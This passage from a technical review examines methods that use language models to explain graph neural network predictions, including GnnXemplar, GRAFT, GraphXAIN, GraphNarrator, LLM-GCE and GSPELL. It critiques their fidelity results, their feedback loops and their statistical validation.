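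A summary stays the same length however many neighbours a node has, but it grows with the number of features. The Questions dataset has 301 features, and the GNN trained on it has three layers, so a full summary would contain more than 1,200 numbers, and 60 summaries would contain more than 72,000. The published prompts for this dataset list three features per node and no differences, apparently to save space.

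The sampling plan has two further problems. First, with k at 5, a node appears on five lists on average, so only an exceptionally central exemplar would have 50 reverse neighbours, and the paper doesn't explain what happens when an exemplar has fewer. Second, a negative node can belong to the same class as the exemplar even though it is outside the exemplar's group. Most users in Questions are active, so most negatives for an "active" exemplar would be active too. A rule that rejects them would describe the group correctly but get the GNN's class wrong. The target is the GNN's class in the paper's text but membership of the group in the prompts. Combining the exemplars' rules reduces this conflict, since one rule can accept a node that another rejects.

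### The write-test-revise loop

The loop follows Self-Refine, a general method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own output. GnnXemplar adds a program that finds the errors.

1. The language model receives the node summaries and the outline of a Python function. It fills in the function, which must return 1 for nodes in the exemplar's group and 0 for the rest.
2. A program runs the function and lists the nodes that it gets wrong.
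3. The language model receives the function and the summaries of those nodes. It names the single most important change, without writing any code.
4. In a separate request, it receives the earlier functions with their scores and the feedback, and writes a new function.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the function is right on 95% of the validation nodes or the loop has run five times.

The language model then translates the finished function into English. The rule for a class is the OR of the functions for its exemplars.

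Armgaan and colleagues print the code for the Rule Learning class of TAGCora, a version of the Cora citation network that includes the papers' text. The class has two exemplars, each with its own function. The first function gives a paper 0.5 points if its text contains "ILP", "meta-knowledge" or "hypothesis space". It adds 0.3 if more than 80% of the paper's direct neighbours are in the class, and 0.2 if more than 80% of the nodes two hops away are. A paper needs 0.5 points to qualify. The second function has the same form, but uses different keywords and lower thresholds of 70% and 50%.

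The points make the rule look more complicated than it is. A keyword is enough alone, and otherwise a paper must meet both neighbour conditions. Any paper that meets the first function's neighbour conditions also meets the second's, so the whole rule reduces to:

Rule Learning IF (text contains a keyword from either list) OR (more than 70% of direct neighbours AND more than 50% of nodes two hops away are in the class)

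This is far shorter than a LogicXGNN rule for such a graph would be, and it uses text and continuous quantities.

### Fidelity on eight graphs

Armgaan and colleagues tested GnnXemplar on four graphs with homophily (TAGCora, Citeseer, WikiCS and ogbn-arxiv, a network of 169,343 papers in 40 classes) and four with heterophily (Amazon-ratings, Questions, Minesweeper and BA-Shapes). Questions links users of Yandex Q, a question-and-answer site, and the task is to predict who stays active. Minesweeper is a grid of cells, some of which contain mines, as in the computer game. BA-Shapes is an artificial graph with small house-shaped groups of nodes attached, and the classes are positions in a house.

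| Dataset | GnnXemplar | GNNInterpreter | GCNeuron | GLGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora | 0.83 | not applicable | 0.51 | no formula |
| Citeseer | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no formula |
| WikiCS | 0.78 | not applicable | out of memory | out of memory |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.84 | not applicable | out of memory | out of memory |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.82 | not applicable | 0.56 | no formula |
| Questions | 0.92 | not applicable | out of memory | out of memory |
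| Minesweeper | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

GNNInterpreter generates graphs typical of a class, and GCNeuron finds subgraphs that activate particular parts of the network. Neither produces a rule, so Armgaan and colleagues made one for each method by joining its subgraphs with OR. They also had to turn node classification into graph classification by cutting out each node's neighbourhood and giving that subgraph the node's label. GNNInterpreter's rules require exact matching, so they cannot be applied to graphs with continuous features.

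A score of 0.50 is no better than chance here. GNNInterpreter's rule for Citeseer accepted every test node, half of which were in the class. GLGExplainer's score of 0.22 on Minesweeper is so far below chance that something may have gone wrong in adapting the method.

The table is good evidence that methods based on exact subgraphs fail on large graphs, but weaker evidence for the language model, because none of the baselines received the same information. The experiments don't include the natural comparison, a decision tree trained on the same node summaries.

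Rules written without a language model can do well on graphs like these. Cavalcante and Rocha report a fidelity of 90.7% on Cora with 77 rules, compared with 78.6% and 318 rules for LogicXGNN. Their method reached 83.5% on Citeseer with 72 rules, and 99.9% on PubMed, a network of papers about diabetes, with 31. These figures are not comparable with GnnXemplar's, because Cavalcante and Rocha explain a simplified kind of GNN and use their rules to pick one class from all of them, while each GnnXemplar rule is a yes-or-no test for a single class. A set of 77 rules is also much longer than the two-part rule for the Rule Learning class.

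GnnXemplar's fidelity also depends on which kind of GNN it explains. On TAGCora, Armgaan and colleagues trained three common kinds, which differ in how they combine the neighbours' numbers. Fidelity was 77% for GraphSAGE, 79% for GCN and 83% for GAT. GAT was also the most accurate, at 74% compared with 69% for the other two.

The rules for Questions helped find a fault in the GNN. Inactive users in the data mostly link to active ones, but GnnXemplar's rule for the inactive class requires at least half of a user's neighbours to be inactive. When Armgaan and colleagues plotted the neighbourhoods of some inactive users, they found that the GNN had wrongly classified the active neighbours as inactive too. They conclude that it had learned homophily, the tendency of neighbours to share a class, for both classes. They think the imbalance in the data caused this, since assuming homophily is usually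 right when almost everyone is active. The problem wasn't visible in the network's overall accuracy, which was 97%.

### What the parts contribute

Armgaan and colleagues tested the choice of exemplars by replacing them with the same number of random nodes from each class, and fidelity fell noticeably. They also tested the loop by asking the language model for a rule in a single attempt. Fidelity fell on every dataset and varied more from run to run.

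The second experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of trying more than once. A language model's answers vary somewhat from one attempt to the next, so the best of five independent attempts would also beat a single attempt. Running those five attempts would take no more computation than the loop, and comparing the two results would show whether the feedback adds anything.

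The settings also affect fidelity, though less than the loop does. On WikiCS, fidelity was 0.72 with k at 1, 0.78 at 5, 0.72 at 20 and 0.69 at 100. On Questions, it fell from 0.92 with k at 5 to 0.86 at 100. A larger k makes each group bigger and more varied, so a single rule fits it less well.

Fidelity varied in a similar way with the number of example nodes. It was highest with 20 positive and 20 negative nodes, lower with 1 or 5, and lower again with 100 or 200. Armgaan and colleagues attribute the drop at 100 and 200 to the language model's difficulty in picking out what matters from so much data. They recommend 20, but list 50 among the settings for their main experiments. The choice between 20 and 50 probably makes little difference, because the best scores in this test (0.78 on WikiCS and 0.92 on Questions) equal those in the main results.

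### When the feedback is wrong

The published prompts for Questions show the loop going wrong. The exemplar is node 11757, an inactive user, and "class 1" means inactive. The language model's first rule was:

in the group IF (third feature > 3.0) AND (share of direct neighbours in class 1 ≥ 0.5)

This rule was right on 46% of the positive nodes and 100% of the negative ones. All its errors were therefore false negatives (nodes it wrongly rejected), so it needed to be less strict. The language model instead advised raising the neighbour threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. It wrote that the current threshold was "too lenient" and let in nodes from outside the group, although the prompt reported no such errors.

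Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 could only make the rule worse. Every node that passes at 0.7 also passes at 0.5, so the new rule cannot accept any node that the old one rejected. The old rule already classified every negative node correctly, so the new one cannot improve on those either.

The prompts give the figures for seven nodes, including the exemplar. The last column shows an alternative rule that drops the feature and requires only that at least 40% of direct neighbours are in class 1.

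| Node | In the group? | Third feature | Neighbours in class 1 | First rule | With 0.7 | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11757 (exemplar) | yes | 3.95 | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| 2593 | yes | 3.93 | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| 9375 | yes | 0.05 | 100% | no | no | yes |
| 1920 | yes | 0.61 | 43% | no | no | yes |
| 15365 | yes | 0.59 | 100% | no | no | yes |
| 32414 | no | −0.06 | 0% | no | no | no |
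| 14315 | no | 0.49 | 0% | no | no | no |

The feedback request listed nodes 1920 and 15365 as the errors. Both have a third feature of about 0.6, far below the 3.0 that the rule requires, so changing the neighbour threshold alone could not correct either error. All of node 15365's neighbours are already in class 1. The language model said that changing the feature threshold might also help, but ranked this second.

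The first rule also rejects node 9375, which was one of only two positive examples in the first prompt besides the exemplar. The language model seems to have built the rule on an unusual value that the exemplar and node 2593 share. The alternative gets all seven nodes right, but many rules can fit seven nodes, so this doesn't prove that it would do well on others. It may also be too general to pick out the exemplar's group.

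The prompts are probably shortened versions of the real ones. The score of 46% matches 29 out of 63, which would mean 34 false negatives, but the request lists two. The total of 63 also differs from the stated sample of 50. Still, the language model's advice would be wrong with any number of false negatives, as long as there were no false positives.

Such advice wastes one of the five rounds, but the loop limits the damage because running the next function would show that it had not improved. The finished rule for inactive users still has a neighbour threshold of 50%, so either the language model did not follow its own advice or a later round reversed the change. Missed nodes were still a problem on WikiCS, where the final rules failed to accept 42% of the nodes that they should have.

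A program could have prevented this error by checking which conditions each false negative fails and including them in the request. Here it would have reported that both nodes fail the feature condition and only one fails the neighbour condition. This check is simple arithmetic and doesn't need a language model.

### Why 95% on the validation nodes is weak evidence

The loop stops early if a function is right on 95% of the validation nodes. With 50 positive and 50 negative nodes, 40 are for validation, so the function needs to get 38 right. The standard 95% confidence interval for that score puts the function's true accuracy between about 83% and 99%. With the recommended 20 positive and 20 negative nodes, only 16 are for validation, so the function has to get all 16 right, and its true accuracy could still be as low as about 81%.

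Repeated tries make this worse, because the loop keeps the first function that passes, and a function can pass partly by luck. A function that is right on 90% of all nodes has a 22% chance of getting at least 38 out of 40 right. If the language model wrote five such functions and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71%. Successive versions of a function tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance is lower, but still higher than for a single try.

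The language model may have seen the validation nodes while revising the function. The paper says the feedback includes all the nodes that the function got wrong, but doesn't say whether these include validation nodes. If they do, the language model could add conditions to fix those particular nodes, and a high validation score would be very weak evidence that the function works on new ones.

The published fidelities don't have this problem, because Armgaan and colleagues measured them on separate test nodes. All eight are below the loop's 95% target. Overfitting to the validation nodes could explain part of the gap, as could functions that never reached 95% in five rounds or test nodes that resemble none of the exemplars.

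### Newer language models

The language model in these experiments was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and fast model. According to *model versions*, Google's list of release and retirement dates, Google released its two versions in May and September 2024 and withdrew them a year later, so nobody can now repeat the original runs exactly. Google's recommended replacement, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, had a retirement date of June 2026. No rerun of GnnXemplar with a 2026 model appears to have been published.

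The closest successor is *GRAFT*, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 but leaves out the testing. It picks ten exemplars per class, starting near the centre of the class and repeatedly adding the node farthest from those already chosen. For each exemplar, it estimates how much each feature contributes to the GNN's score for the class by raising the features from zero to their real values in 50 steps and adding up the effects. It averages the results over the exemplars and gives the top 15 features to the language model. The language model writes a rule, checks it once against the same list, and rewrites it if it finds possible improvements.

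No program runs a *GRAFT* rule on a node, so the rules have no fidelity score. The paper's scores are for the lists of features. Without a test, unsupported statements can stay in a rule. For example, the rule for papers on theory in Cora includes the claim that another class, Reinforcement Learning, "scores near zero on these terms". The published prompt gives scores for one class at a time, so the language model had no basis for this comparison unless the background text supplied more information. By contrast, a false condition in one of GnnXemplar's functions would tend to cause errors that the program could count.

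*GRAFT* also raises doubts about how much the choice of exemplars matters. When random exemplars replaced the chosen ones, the top 20 features preserved slightly more of the GNN's accuracy on all three graphs tested (0.776 compared with 0.756 on Cora, for example). The advantage of the chosen exemplars was that they gave the same features every time, as any method without randomness would. The finding about random exemplars doesn't contradict GnnXemplar's result, because *GRAFT* averages over its exemplars, while GnnXemplar builds a separate rule around each one.

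Better evidence about current language models comes from outside graph learning. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 32 models that predict how patients fare after a stroke. It could write code and query each model with any inputs, but could not see inside it, and had to write a formula that reproduced the model's output. On patients whom neither the language model nor the audited models had seen, the formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the output on average, compared with 95.9% for formulas that an analyst fitted by a standard method.

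However, GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. Liu and Yang describe such a formula as something to test, and say that a clinician could not read it at a glance. A better language model can therefore improve the agreement without making the explanation easier to understand. GnnXemplar puts no explicit limit on the length of its functions, so a newer model might write much longer ones to reach 95%.

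The language model also reported problems in the clinical models, and 60% of the checkable reports failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described behaviour that was present in the clinical model but too small to pass. For 15% of the checkable reports, the program could not find the reported behaviour at all. Even a strong current language model therefore needs a program to check what it writes.

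Letting the language model choose its own test inputs may matter as much as using the newer model. GPT-6 Astra chose its own inputs and used its tool a median of 12 times per run, while GnnXemplar's language model is given only a fixed sample of nodes. If GnnXemplar's model had access to the GNN, it could lower node 11757's third feature from 3.95 to 0.6 and check whether the predicted class changed. This would directly test whether the feature matters, which a list of existing nodes can't show with certainty.

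*Evolving Explanations* (2026) uses a different check for models that are already mathematical formulas. One language model describes the formula in words, and a second tries to recover the formula from the description alone. If the recovered formula is too far from the original, the first model writes a more detailed description. A GNN has no short formula to recover, but the second model could turn an English rule into a function, and a program could compare the function's outputs with the GNN's.

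### Choosing the sample, the rounds and the test

In such a loop, the nodes that the language model reads should be separate from the nodes used to score its rules. Twenty positive and twenty negative examples seem to be enough for the model to read, and more can make the rules worse. Scoring can use far more than 16 or 40 validation nodes, because it needs no language model and the GNN provides the correct answers. If the rules score 95% on 400 nodes, their true accuracy is likely between about 92% and 97%. If an exemplar has too few reverse neighbours for this, nodes that are closer to it than to any other exemplar can make up the difference.

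Nodes in a graph are not independent, which makes any such range too narrow. Two nodes with mostly the same neighbours are likely to be right or wrong together. Liu and Yang faced a similar problem, because they ran the language model three times on each clinical model and the three runs always agreed. They used a standard correction for the effective number of cases:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

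Here n is the number of cases, m is the size of each group of related cases, and ρ is the correlation within a group. The 72 runs on models with planted flaws had m = 3 and ρ = 1, so they counted as 24 independent cases. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, 400 test nodes would count as about 143.

Five rounds are a reasonable limit if the validation set is large. More rounds give the language model more chances to write a function that passes by luck, so the validation set should grow with the number of rounds. The program should keep the best function so far, since the latest one may be based on bad feedback. Comparing this function with the best one from independent first attempts, using the same number of requests, can help show whether the feedback is useful.

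The final test should run only once, on nodes that weren't used to write, revise or choose the functions. It should cover the class's whole rule as well as each function in it. A function that wrongly accepts 3% of the nodes outside the class has a 54% chance of making no errors on 20 negative nodes. Joining ten such functions with OR gives a rule that wrongly accepts 30% of the nodes outside the class if the functions' errors don't overlap. Comparing the rule with a decision tree trained on the same summaries and tested on the same nodes would show how much the language model adds.

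## Explaining a single prediction in prose

Users often want an explanation of one case rather than a whole class. For example, they may want to know why a network flagged a particular account as fraudulent. GNNExplainer explains a case with a subgraph and a few features, but a language model can write the explanation in prose.

GraphXAIN (Cedro and Martens, 2024) and GraphNarrator run an ordinary explainer and have a language model turn its output into prose. LLM-GCE (He et al., November 2024) describes a change to a molecule that would flip the prediction. GSPELL (Baghershahi et al., ACL, July 2026) feeds the GNN's embeddings directly to a language model, without a separate explainer.

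The systems differ most in what the language model learns about the GNN:

| System | What the language model receives from the GNN | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| GraphXAIN | the prediction, and GNNExplainer's subgraph and feature scores | a story of two or three paragraphs |
| GraphNarrator, in training | the predicted class and an importance score for each word | an explanation that goes through the nodes in turn |
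| GraphNarrator, in use | the predicted class | the same |
| LLM-GCE | the GNN's probability for each altered molecule | the name of a group of atoms to swap in |
| GSPELL | the predicted class and the nodes' embeddings | a sentence and a yes-or-no verdict on each neighbour |

### Narrating an explainer's output

Cedro and Martens tested GraphXAIN on two GNNs. One predicts whether an NBA basketball player earns more than the median salary, using a graph of 400 players who interact on Twitter. The other predicts a film's IMDB rating, using a graph of 1,000 films that are linked if they share an actor. For each prediction, GNNExplainer picks out the seven most important nodes and the seven most important features. GPT-4o receives these with their weights, the feature values, the neighbours' labels and the prediction.

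Cedro and Martens distinguish a narrative, which connects features by cause and effect, from a description, which only lists them. They want narratives, but GNNExplainer doesn't supply causes. Its score for a feature shows how much the feature matters, not whether it raises or lowers the predicted salary. The prompt therefore asks the language model to suggest why a feature "contributed in a certain direction" and to bring in outside knowledge. The resulting reasons are the language model's guesses, and they change to suit the prediction:

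| Feature | Prediction | Interpretation in the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Plays as a small forward | player 57: high salary | small forwards often earn more |
| Plays as a small forward | player 379: low salary | small forwards less often earn a high salary |
| Low revenue | *8½*: rating of 7.96 | may go with high artistic value |
| Revenue | *Amélie*: rating of 7.92 | suggests commercial success |

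The two statements about small forwards contradict each other. A GNN can treat the same feature differently in different cases, but both statements are general claims about basketball salaries. When GNNExplainer returned 14 nodes for player 379 instead of seven, GPT-4o wrote a third version, saying the position is common among high earners but adds little to the player's value.

The narrative for player 57 also departs from the explainer's output. It omits the feature with the highest score, another position (power forward-center), although GPT-4o was prompted to start with the most important features. It presents the player's Twitter links as support for a high salary, while noting that one of the most heavily weighted links is to a player with a low salary.

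The players in the NBA data are anonymous. Cedro and Martens expect that real names would make the narratives more effective, because GPT-4o could then use facts about each player from its training data. Those facts would probably make the narratives more convincing, but the GNN cannot have based its prediction on them if it never received them.

Cedro and Martens evaluated the narratives by surveying 20 researchers and practitioners about their impressions of them. They did not measure whether the narratives match the GNN, and left quantitative measures to future work.

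### Filtering the text for faithfulness

GraphNarrator also starts from an explainer, but it scores the language model's text and trains on the best examples. It works on text-attributed graphs, where the explainer can score single words. The process has six steps:

1. An explainer scores every word in the target node's neighbourhood for its importance to the prediction.
2. A program arranges the neighbourhood as a document. The target node comes first, each neighbour gets a section, and the neighbours' neighbours get subsections. The program leaves out nodes with no important words and writes each remaining word's score after it in brackets.
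3. GPT-4o mini reads the document and the predicted class, and writes candidate explanations.
4. A program gives each candidate three scores, two for faithfulness and one for brevity.
5. The program selects 50 candidates that are in the top half on all three scores and fine-tunes GPT-4o mini on them. Steps 3 to 5 run five or ten times, depending on the dataset.
6. The best explanations become training data for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is the finished explainer.

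One faithfulness score measures whether the explanation helps to recover the important words. The program hides them in the document and asks another language model, Gemma 2 2B, how likely they are with and without the explanation:

score = log [ P(hidden words | rest of document, explanation) / P(hidden words | rest of document) ]

Suppose the hidden word is "probabilistic", and Gemma gives it a probability of 0.02 without the explanation and 0.10 with it. The score is log 5, or about 1.6. The other faithfulness score applies the same idea to the predicted class, after removing any words in the explanation that reveal the class. The brevity score is the length of the explanation divided by the length of the document.

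The developers tested GraphNarrator on Cora, on DBLP (a citation network of 110,757 papers) and on a network of 41,551 history books that customers buy or view together. The main measure was simulatability, the share of cases in which the predicted class can be inferred from the explanation. GraphNarrator scored 0.97 on Cora, 0.95 on DBLP and 0.96 on the books. GPT-4o, given only the texts and the predicted class and used without further training, scored 0.95, 0.82 and 0.89.

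These scores may owe little to information about the GNN. The word scores are the only thing the language model learns about the GNN beyond its prediction, and leaving them out made almost no difference on Cora:

| Version | Simulatability | Recovery of the top 10% of words | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphNarrator | 0.97 | 0.418 | 0.315 |
| GraphNarrator without word scores | 0.97 | 0.402 | 0.343 |
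| GPT-4o without training | 0.95 | 0.414 | 0.357 |

A language model that knows the predicted class is "Reinforcement Learning" can guess that the words "reinforcement" and "learning" were important. The guess will be right if the GNN relies on such obvious words but wrong if it relies on something unexpected, which is when a user most needs an explanation.

The trained explainer receives the texts and the predicted class but not the word scores, so it can only apply patterns that it learned from explanations of other nodes. The published prompt for this setting still includes an instruction to "make good use of" the missing scores.

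Among the history books, the GNN put a book about Cambodia in the class "Europe", although "Asia" was available. According to GraphNarrator's explanation, words such as "cambodia", "year" and "translation" suggest a context that may be relevant to Europe, and so do "english" and "french". The GNN may have relied on "english" and "french", which would be useful to know. But the prompt calls for a text that "justifies the classification result", so the explanation gives reasons for the class without mentioning that it looks wrong.

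Both systems depend on the output of a separate explainer. If GNNExplainer selects the wrong features, GPT-4o will still give convincing reasons for them. Baghershahi and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to avoid using a separate explainer. *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* adds that how a language model produces such text is "another black box".

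### Describing a change that would flip the prediction

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change the prediction. In the toy citation graph, paper B uses the word "neural" twice and its neighbours use it five times on average. The network averages these two numbers to get 3.5, and so puts B in "machine learning". If B did not use the word, its value would be (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5, below the threshold of 3, and the network would put it in "other". Anyone with access to the network can check this claim by running the network on the altered input, but the narratives in GraphXAIN cannot be checked this way.

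LLM-GCE searches for counterfactuals of molecules. The obvious method, which He and colleagues tried first, is to ask a language model for an altered molecule. GPT-3.5 refused the request. GPT-4 wrote molecules in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but none changed the GNN's prediction on any of five datasets. Both models are old, so the result doesn't show what a current one could do.

LLM-GCE therefore has the language model describe the change in words and trains a separate network to build the molecule:

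1. GPT-4 reads a molecule in SMILES and fills in a fixed sentence. The sentence names up to four functional groups, which are groups of atoms with characteristic chemical behaviour, and the one that may matter most for the property.
2. A text encoder, BERT, learns to give each sentence an embedding close to the GNN's embedding of the same molecule.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo suggests a replacement for the most influential group, which gives a new sentence.
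4. BERT turns the new sentence into an embedding, and a decoder combines it with the GNN's embedding of the original molecule. The decoder outputs a probability for every possible bond and keeps those above 0.5. It also chooses a type for each atom and bond.
5. The GNN classifies the result. Training rewards the decoder for reaching the desired class and for staying close to the original molecule.
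6. GPT-3.5 Turbo receives the new molecule and the GNN's probability for the desired class, and swaps one functional group in the sentence. This feedback runs three times in each round of training.

BERT and the decoder together form what He and colleagues call a counterfactual autoencoder. It learns to produce an altered version of its input, rather than reproduce the input as an ordinary autoencoder does.

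Validity is the share of molecules for which the altered version gets the desired class. He et al. calculated it with and without a check that the altered molecule is chemically possible, meaning that each atom has an allowed number of bonds. CLEAR, which uses no language model, is the strongest of the other methods on this test.

| Dataset | GNN accuracy (%) | LLM-GCE validity, no check (%) | LLM-GCE validity, with check (%) | CLEAR validity, with check (%) |
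|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 99.4 | 100 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Mutagenicity | 76.2 | 100 | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| BBBP | 85.0 | 100 | 38.3 | 9.6 |
| ClinTox | 78.3 | 100 | 30.9 | 1.3 |
| Tox21 | 97.4 | 100 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

LLM-GCE did better than CLEAR on four of the five datasets, and many of CLEAR's successes were only unconnected carbon atoms, which pass the check. But even on BBBP, most of LLM-GCE's results were impossible molecules. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points on ClinTox.

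An impossible molecule still shows something true about the GNN, which does assign it to the other class. But the training data contained nothing like it, so the GNN's output is weak evidence of how it treats real molecules. CLEAR also reached 100% on every dataset without the check, which suggests that these GNNs' predictions are easy to flip with graphs that don't resemble molecules.

Some of the chemically possible molecules may not be real counterfactuals either. He and colleagues present one BBBP molecule as a success, but the SMILES text printed for LLM-GCE's output is identical to the text for the "ground-truth", which is apparently the original molecule. If so, the prediction cannot have changed. The average distances on ClinTox raise the same concern. The chemically possible counterfactuals were 0.95 from their originals on average, compared with 42.89 for all counterfactuals. By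 the published formula, removing a single bond should add at least 10 to the distance, so few of the possible ones can have lost any bonds, although replacing a functional group usually removes some.

LLM-GCE can also add atoms that don't belong in the molecule. One Tox21 molecule contains only carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen. LLM-GCE turned its rings into a long chain and added sulfur and oxygen, which He and colleagues describe as hallucinated. Removing feedback significantly lowered validity on BBBP, but validity stopped improving after two rounds of feedback, and He and colleagues suspect that more rounds could make hallucination worse.

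The sentence and the molecule also need separate checks. GPT-4 picks the "most influential" group from the SMILES text and the name of the property, without any information from the GNN, so its choice is a guess about chemistry. The decoder doesn't have to follow the sentence exactly, and if it builds a different group from the one named, a flipped prediction shows only that the GNN predicts a different class for the new molecule. A program could compare the original and new molecules and write the description from the difference.

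### Feeding the network's embeddings to a language model

A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of such lists that a program inserts directly, without corresponding words. *Can we Soft Prompt LLMs for Graph Learning Tasks?* (2024) used a GNN's output as a soft prompt to help a language model with tasks on graphs. GSPELL uses soft prompts to explain a GNN.

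A GNN's embeddings have a different length and meaning from a language model's, so GSPELL needs a translator between them. This is the projector, a small neural network that turns each node's embedding into five soft tokens, each as long as the language model's embedding of a word. The GNN and the language model stay fixed, and only the projector learns. Its training combines two losses, which are quantities that training tries to make small:

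total loss = β × context loss + (1 − β) × contrastive loss

The context loss is small when the average of a node's soft tokens points in the same direction as the language model's embedding of the node's text. The contrastive loss is small when nodes with similar GNN embeddings also have similar soft tokens. For example, if the GNN's embedding of paper A is close to B's and far from E's, A's soft tokens should also be close to B's and far from E's. β is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, whichever works best on validation data.

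The context loss ties the tokens to a node's text, which is the same whatever GNN is being explained. Of the two losses, only the contrastive loss preserves information specific to the GNN. It preserves which nodes are similar, but doesn't show which of them the GNN used for a prediction. A variant called GSPELL+ adds a third loss that ties the tokens to the GNN's output for the node, but it did not consistently do better.

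To explain a prediction, GSPELL gives Llama 3.1 8B the predicted class and the soft tokens of the target node and its neighbours up to two hops away. The GNN has three layers, so nodes three hops away can also affect the prediction. Llama writes one sentence about each neighbour and states whether that node supports the classification. The supporting nodes form the explanation subgraph. Explaining one node takes 31 to 77 seconds, depending on the dataset.

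Llama sometimes refers to nodes that don't exist. GSPELL reduces this by giving Llama the neighbours in small batches and deleting from its answer any node that isn't in the neighbourhood. The filter can catch an invented node number but not an invented description of a real node.

In the paper's main example, the GNN has put a product in "Sports & Outdoors", and the printed prompt contains soft tokens but none of the products' words. Llama describes one neighbour as "possibly a yoga mat or a resistance band", citing its mention of "workout" and "stretching". Llama may have recovered these words from the soft tokens, which training has pushed towards the text, or made them up to fit the category. Baghershahi and colleagues don't print the product's real description, so a reader cannot tell which. In a second example, a product with the same number is in "Health & Personal Care", and Llama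 describes most of its neighbours as health and beauty products.

### GSPELL's fidelity and explanation size

Fidelity here is the share of test nodes that keep their predicted class when the GNN sees only the explanation subgraph. Each cell gives the fidelity as a percentage, then the average number of nodes:

| Explanation | Amazon | Cora | LIAR | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 94.5 / 5.7 | 96.5 / 17.9 | 100 / 474 | 99.0 / 1,931 |
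| PGExplainer | 73.8 / 4.5 | 82.0 / 9.0 | 100 / 1.0 | 90.6 / 296 |
| TAGExplainer | 65.1 / 1.0 | 78.5 / 1.1 | 100 / 1.3 | 76.4 / 1.5 |
| Target node alone | 67.8 / 1.0 | 77.5 / 1.0 | 100 / 1.0 | 72.3 / 1.0 |
| Random subgraph | 91.0 / 7.3 | 93.7 / 18.7 | 100 / 469 | 93.3 / 995 |
| "LLM" | 86.0 / 4.9 | 94.5 / 3.3 | 100 / 2.2 | 91.4 / 21.2 |
| GSPELL | 91.1 / 4.3 | 86.5 / 2.1 | 100 / 1.1 | 86.5 / 12.8 |

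Amazon is a graph of 1,000 products in 47 categories. LIAR links political statements to their speakers and topics, and the task is to rate how true each statement is. GraphNarrator was earlier called TAGExplainer. Its subgraphs contain little more than the target node, and its fidelity is about the same as that of the target node alone.

LIAR can't be used to compare the methods, because the target node alone is always enough to reproduce the prediction. The GNN classifies only 29% of the LIAR test nodes correctly, and its predictions there don't seem to depend on the neighbours. GNNExplainer still returned 474 nodes on average, while PGExplainer gave every edge a weight of zero, which was arguably correct.

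The "LLM" row is the most informative comparison. According to the paper's appendix, this baseline gives Llama the nodes' words but no projected embeddings, so it shows how well a language model can do by judging which neighbours have text that fits the category. On Cora, it reached 94.5% with 3.3 nodes, while GSPELL, which replaces the words with information from the GNN, reached 86.5% with 2.1.

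Baghershahi and colleagues describe GSPELL's balance between fidelity and size as superior, but a simple mixture does almost as well on Cora. Suppose a program used the "LLM" explanation for a random 47% of nodes and the target node alone for the rest. Its explanations would average 2.1 nodes, the same as GSPELL's, and its fidelity would be:

0.47 × 94.5 + 0.53 × 77.5 = 85.5%

GSPELL is one point better. The same calculation gives it an advantage of three points on WikiCS and eight on Amazon.

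The Amazon result did not hold for the other models tested. With four other language models in place of Llama, GSPELL's fidelity on Amazon was 4 to 8 points below the "LLM" baseline's. With Llama and two other kinds of GNN, it was 10 and 12 points below. GSPELL's explanations were smaller than the baseline's in all these cases.

Part of GSPELL's fidelity also comes from post-processing, which the paper doesn't fully explain. On WikiCS, the version with soft tokens but no post-processing scored 80.2% with 3.7 nodes. Post-processing raised this to 86.5% with 12.8 nodes. The paper describes post-processing as removing nodes that don't exist, but removing nodes cannot make a subgraph larger. The "LLM" baseline's output was apparently not post-processed.

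GSPELL's node counts may leave out the target node, in which case its explanations are one node larger than the table shows. With 50 soft tokens per node instead of five, its explanations on Amazon averaged 1.00 node and had a fidelity of 82.5%, while the target node alone had 67.8%. The two fidelities should match if the one node is the target.

### Removing the nodes that the language model cites

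Baghershahi and colleagues also removed the explanation from the graph and measured how far the GNN's accuracy fell. If the GNN relies on the cited nodes, removing them should do more damage than removing the same number at random. The table gives the drop in percentage points:

| Nodes removed | Amazon | Cora | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSPELL's supporting nodes | 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Same number at random | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
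| GSPELL's opposing nodes | 3.0 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| GNNExplainer's nodes | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| Same number at random | 6.9 | 7.8 | 13.1 |

The best evidence for GSPELL comes from removing the supporting nodes. On Cora, this lowered the score by 5.8 points, or about twelve of the 200 test predictions, compared with 1.2 points, or about two predictions, for random nodes. On WikiCS, removing GNNExplainer's nodes did no more damage than removing random ones, probably because the subgraphs were so large.

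The test doesn't show that the soft tokens are responsible, because it did not include the "LLM" baseline. A language model that picks neighbours by their text would also tend to pick nodes that matter to the GNN, since papers on the same topic usually cite each other.

If GSPELL correctly identified the nodes that oppose a classification, removing them should have little effect on accuracy or even improve it. But on Cora and WikiCS, removing them lowered accuracy more than removing the supporting nodes did. This may be because the opposing group is much larger, but the paper reports neither its size nor a comparison with removing random nodes. Baghershahi and colleagues call these scores low and treat them as confirmation that GSPELL detects irrelevant nodes, which is plausible only for Amazon.

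They are more cautious in their limitations section. Llama does not trace the GNN's computation, so its explanations may not give the real causes of a prediction. They write, "we do not provide formal guarantees of causal faithfulness".

### Whether language models read projected embeddings

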